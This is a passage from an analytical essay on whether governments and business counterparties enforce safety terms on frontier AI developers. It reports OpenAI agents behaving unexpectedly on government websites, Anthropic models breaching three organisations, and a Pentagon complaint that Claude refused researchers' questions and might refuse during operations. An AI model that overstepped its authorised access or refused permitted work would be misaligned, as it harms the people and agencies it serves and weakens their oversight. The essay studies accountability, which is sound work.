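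Australia was reacting as a victim and a lawmaker, not enforcing a contract, and its new rules will apply to future incidents. Its response fits the idea that a government with less invested in a developer will be tougher on it, but one country is very little evidence, especially since its own website was the target.

The delay in Australia also shows that even a determined counterparty would find enforcement hard. OpenAI said it learned of the June breach in August, and the government did not hear about it until 10 September. Computertrends notes that companies could decide at the time whether to disclose such incidents. A lender that relied on the borrower to report its own reserves would have the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers' systems, on the same terms as employees. Altman and Nadella have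 supported the idea. If those evaluators also reported to counterparties, a dependent investor would at least know about a breach when deciding whether to excuse it.

American agencies mostly said that OpenAI's agents had done no damage. The Securities and Exchange Commission was not aware of any access to non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. Neither Hindustan Times nor the Los Angeles Times mentioned a penalty from either agency. On those facts, even a strict government might not have imposed one.

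OpenAI itself chose to make the largest reported interruption to its work. It halted development of its models after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the incidents on government sites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pauses may have been expensive and sincere, but they don't show whether a counterparty would have made OpenAI stop, because OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are sufficient. The voluntary accord that several technology leaders signed at the White House in late September doesn't show this either, since they promised to police themselves.

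The lack of reported enforcement is weak evidence that counterparties were lenient. Companies often settle contract disputes in private, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached may have made claims that never reached the press. Some counterparties may also have thought the harm too small to pursue. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were involved in Australia.

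A simpler possibility is that the contracts contained no safety terms to enforce. A lender can forgive a breach only if it set a condition. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's counterparties never asked for safety terms, either they were lenient when they agreed the contracts or they simply hadn't thought of such terms. A proper test of the argument would start with any safety clauses in these contracts, then look at what happened after a breach.

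### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government did cut off a frontier developer, Anthropic, in 2026, but for keeping restrictions on the use of its models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but Bot Mutiny reports that its contracts still ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add language allowing any lawful use to its AI contracts.

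1. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term.
2. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
4. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products.

The department can also stop its contractors from using Claude in department work. This decision does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

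On this account, the department objected to Anthropic's refusal of a new term rather than to any breach of an existing one. The department said its concern was reliability, because Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and people might die as a result. Its evidence included an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that an operation the department was considering would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can limit what its equipment will do. But the restrictions were meant to protect people other than the department, which used its purchasing power to try to remove them.

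The courts have not settled whether the department acted lawfully. In August, a federal judge in California held that a parallel designation was unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law, which the majority read as not requiring bad motive by Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

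The case counts against the simplest version of the inference, that governments will never punish a developer whose systems they use. The Pentagon was willing to spend months removing Claude. In the lending record, Pakistan is a closer match than Argentina because it was cut off in 1998 over its nuclear tests, not its loan programme. Powerful governments can enforce the terms they care about. These cases don't show whether they would also enforce a term that protects outsiders if doing so hurt their own military or their lead over China.

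The same administration took no reported action against OpenAI after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But the two cases involved different agencies and different laws, and the agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents visited said they had found no access to non-public information. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the government treats overly careful developers more harshly than careless ones. A fairer comparison would need two developers that had broken the same safety term in contracts with the same government, where the government could easily replace only one of the developers.
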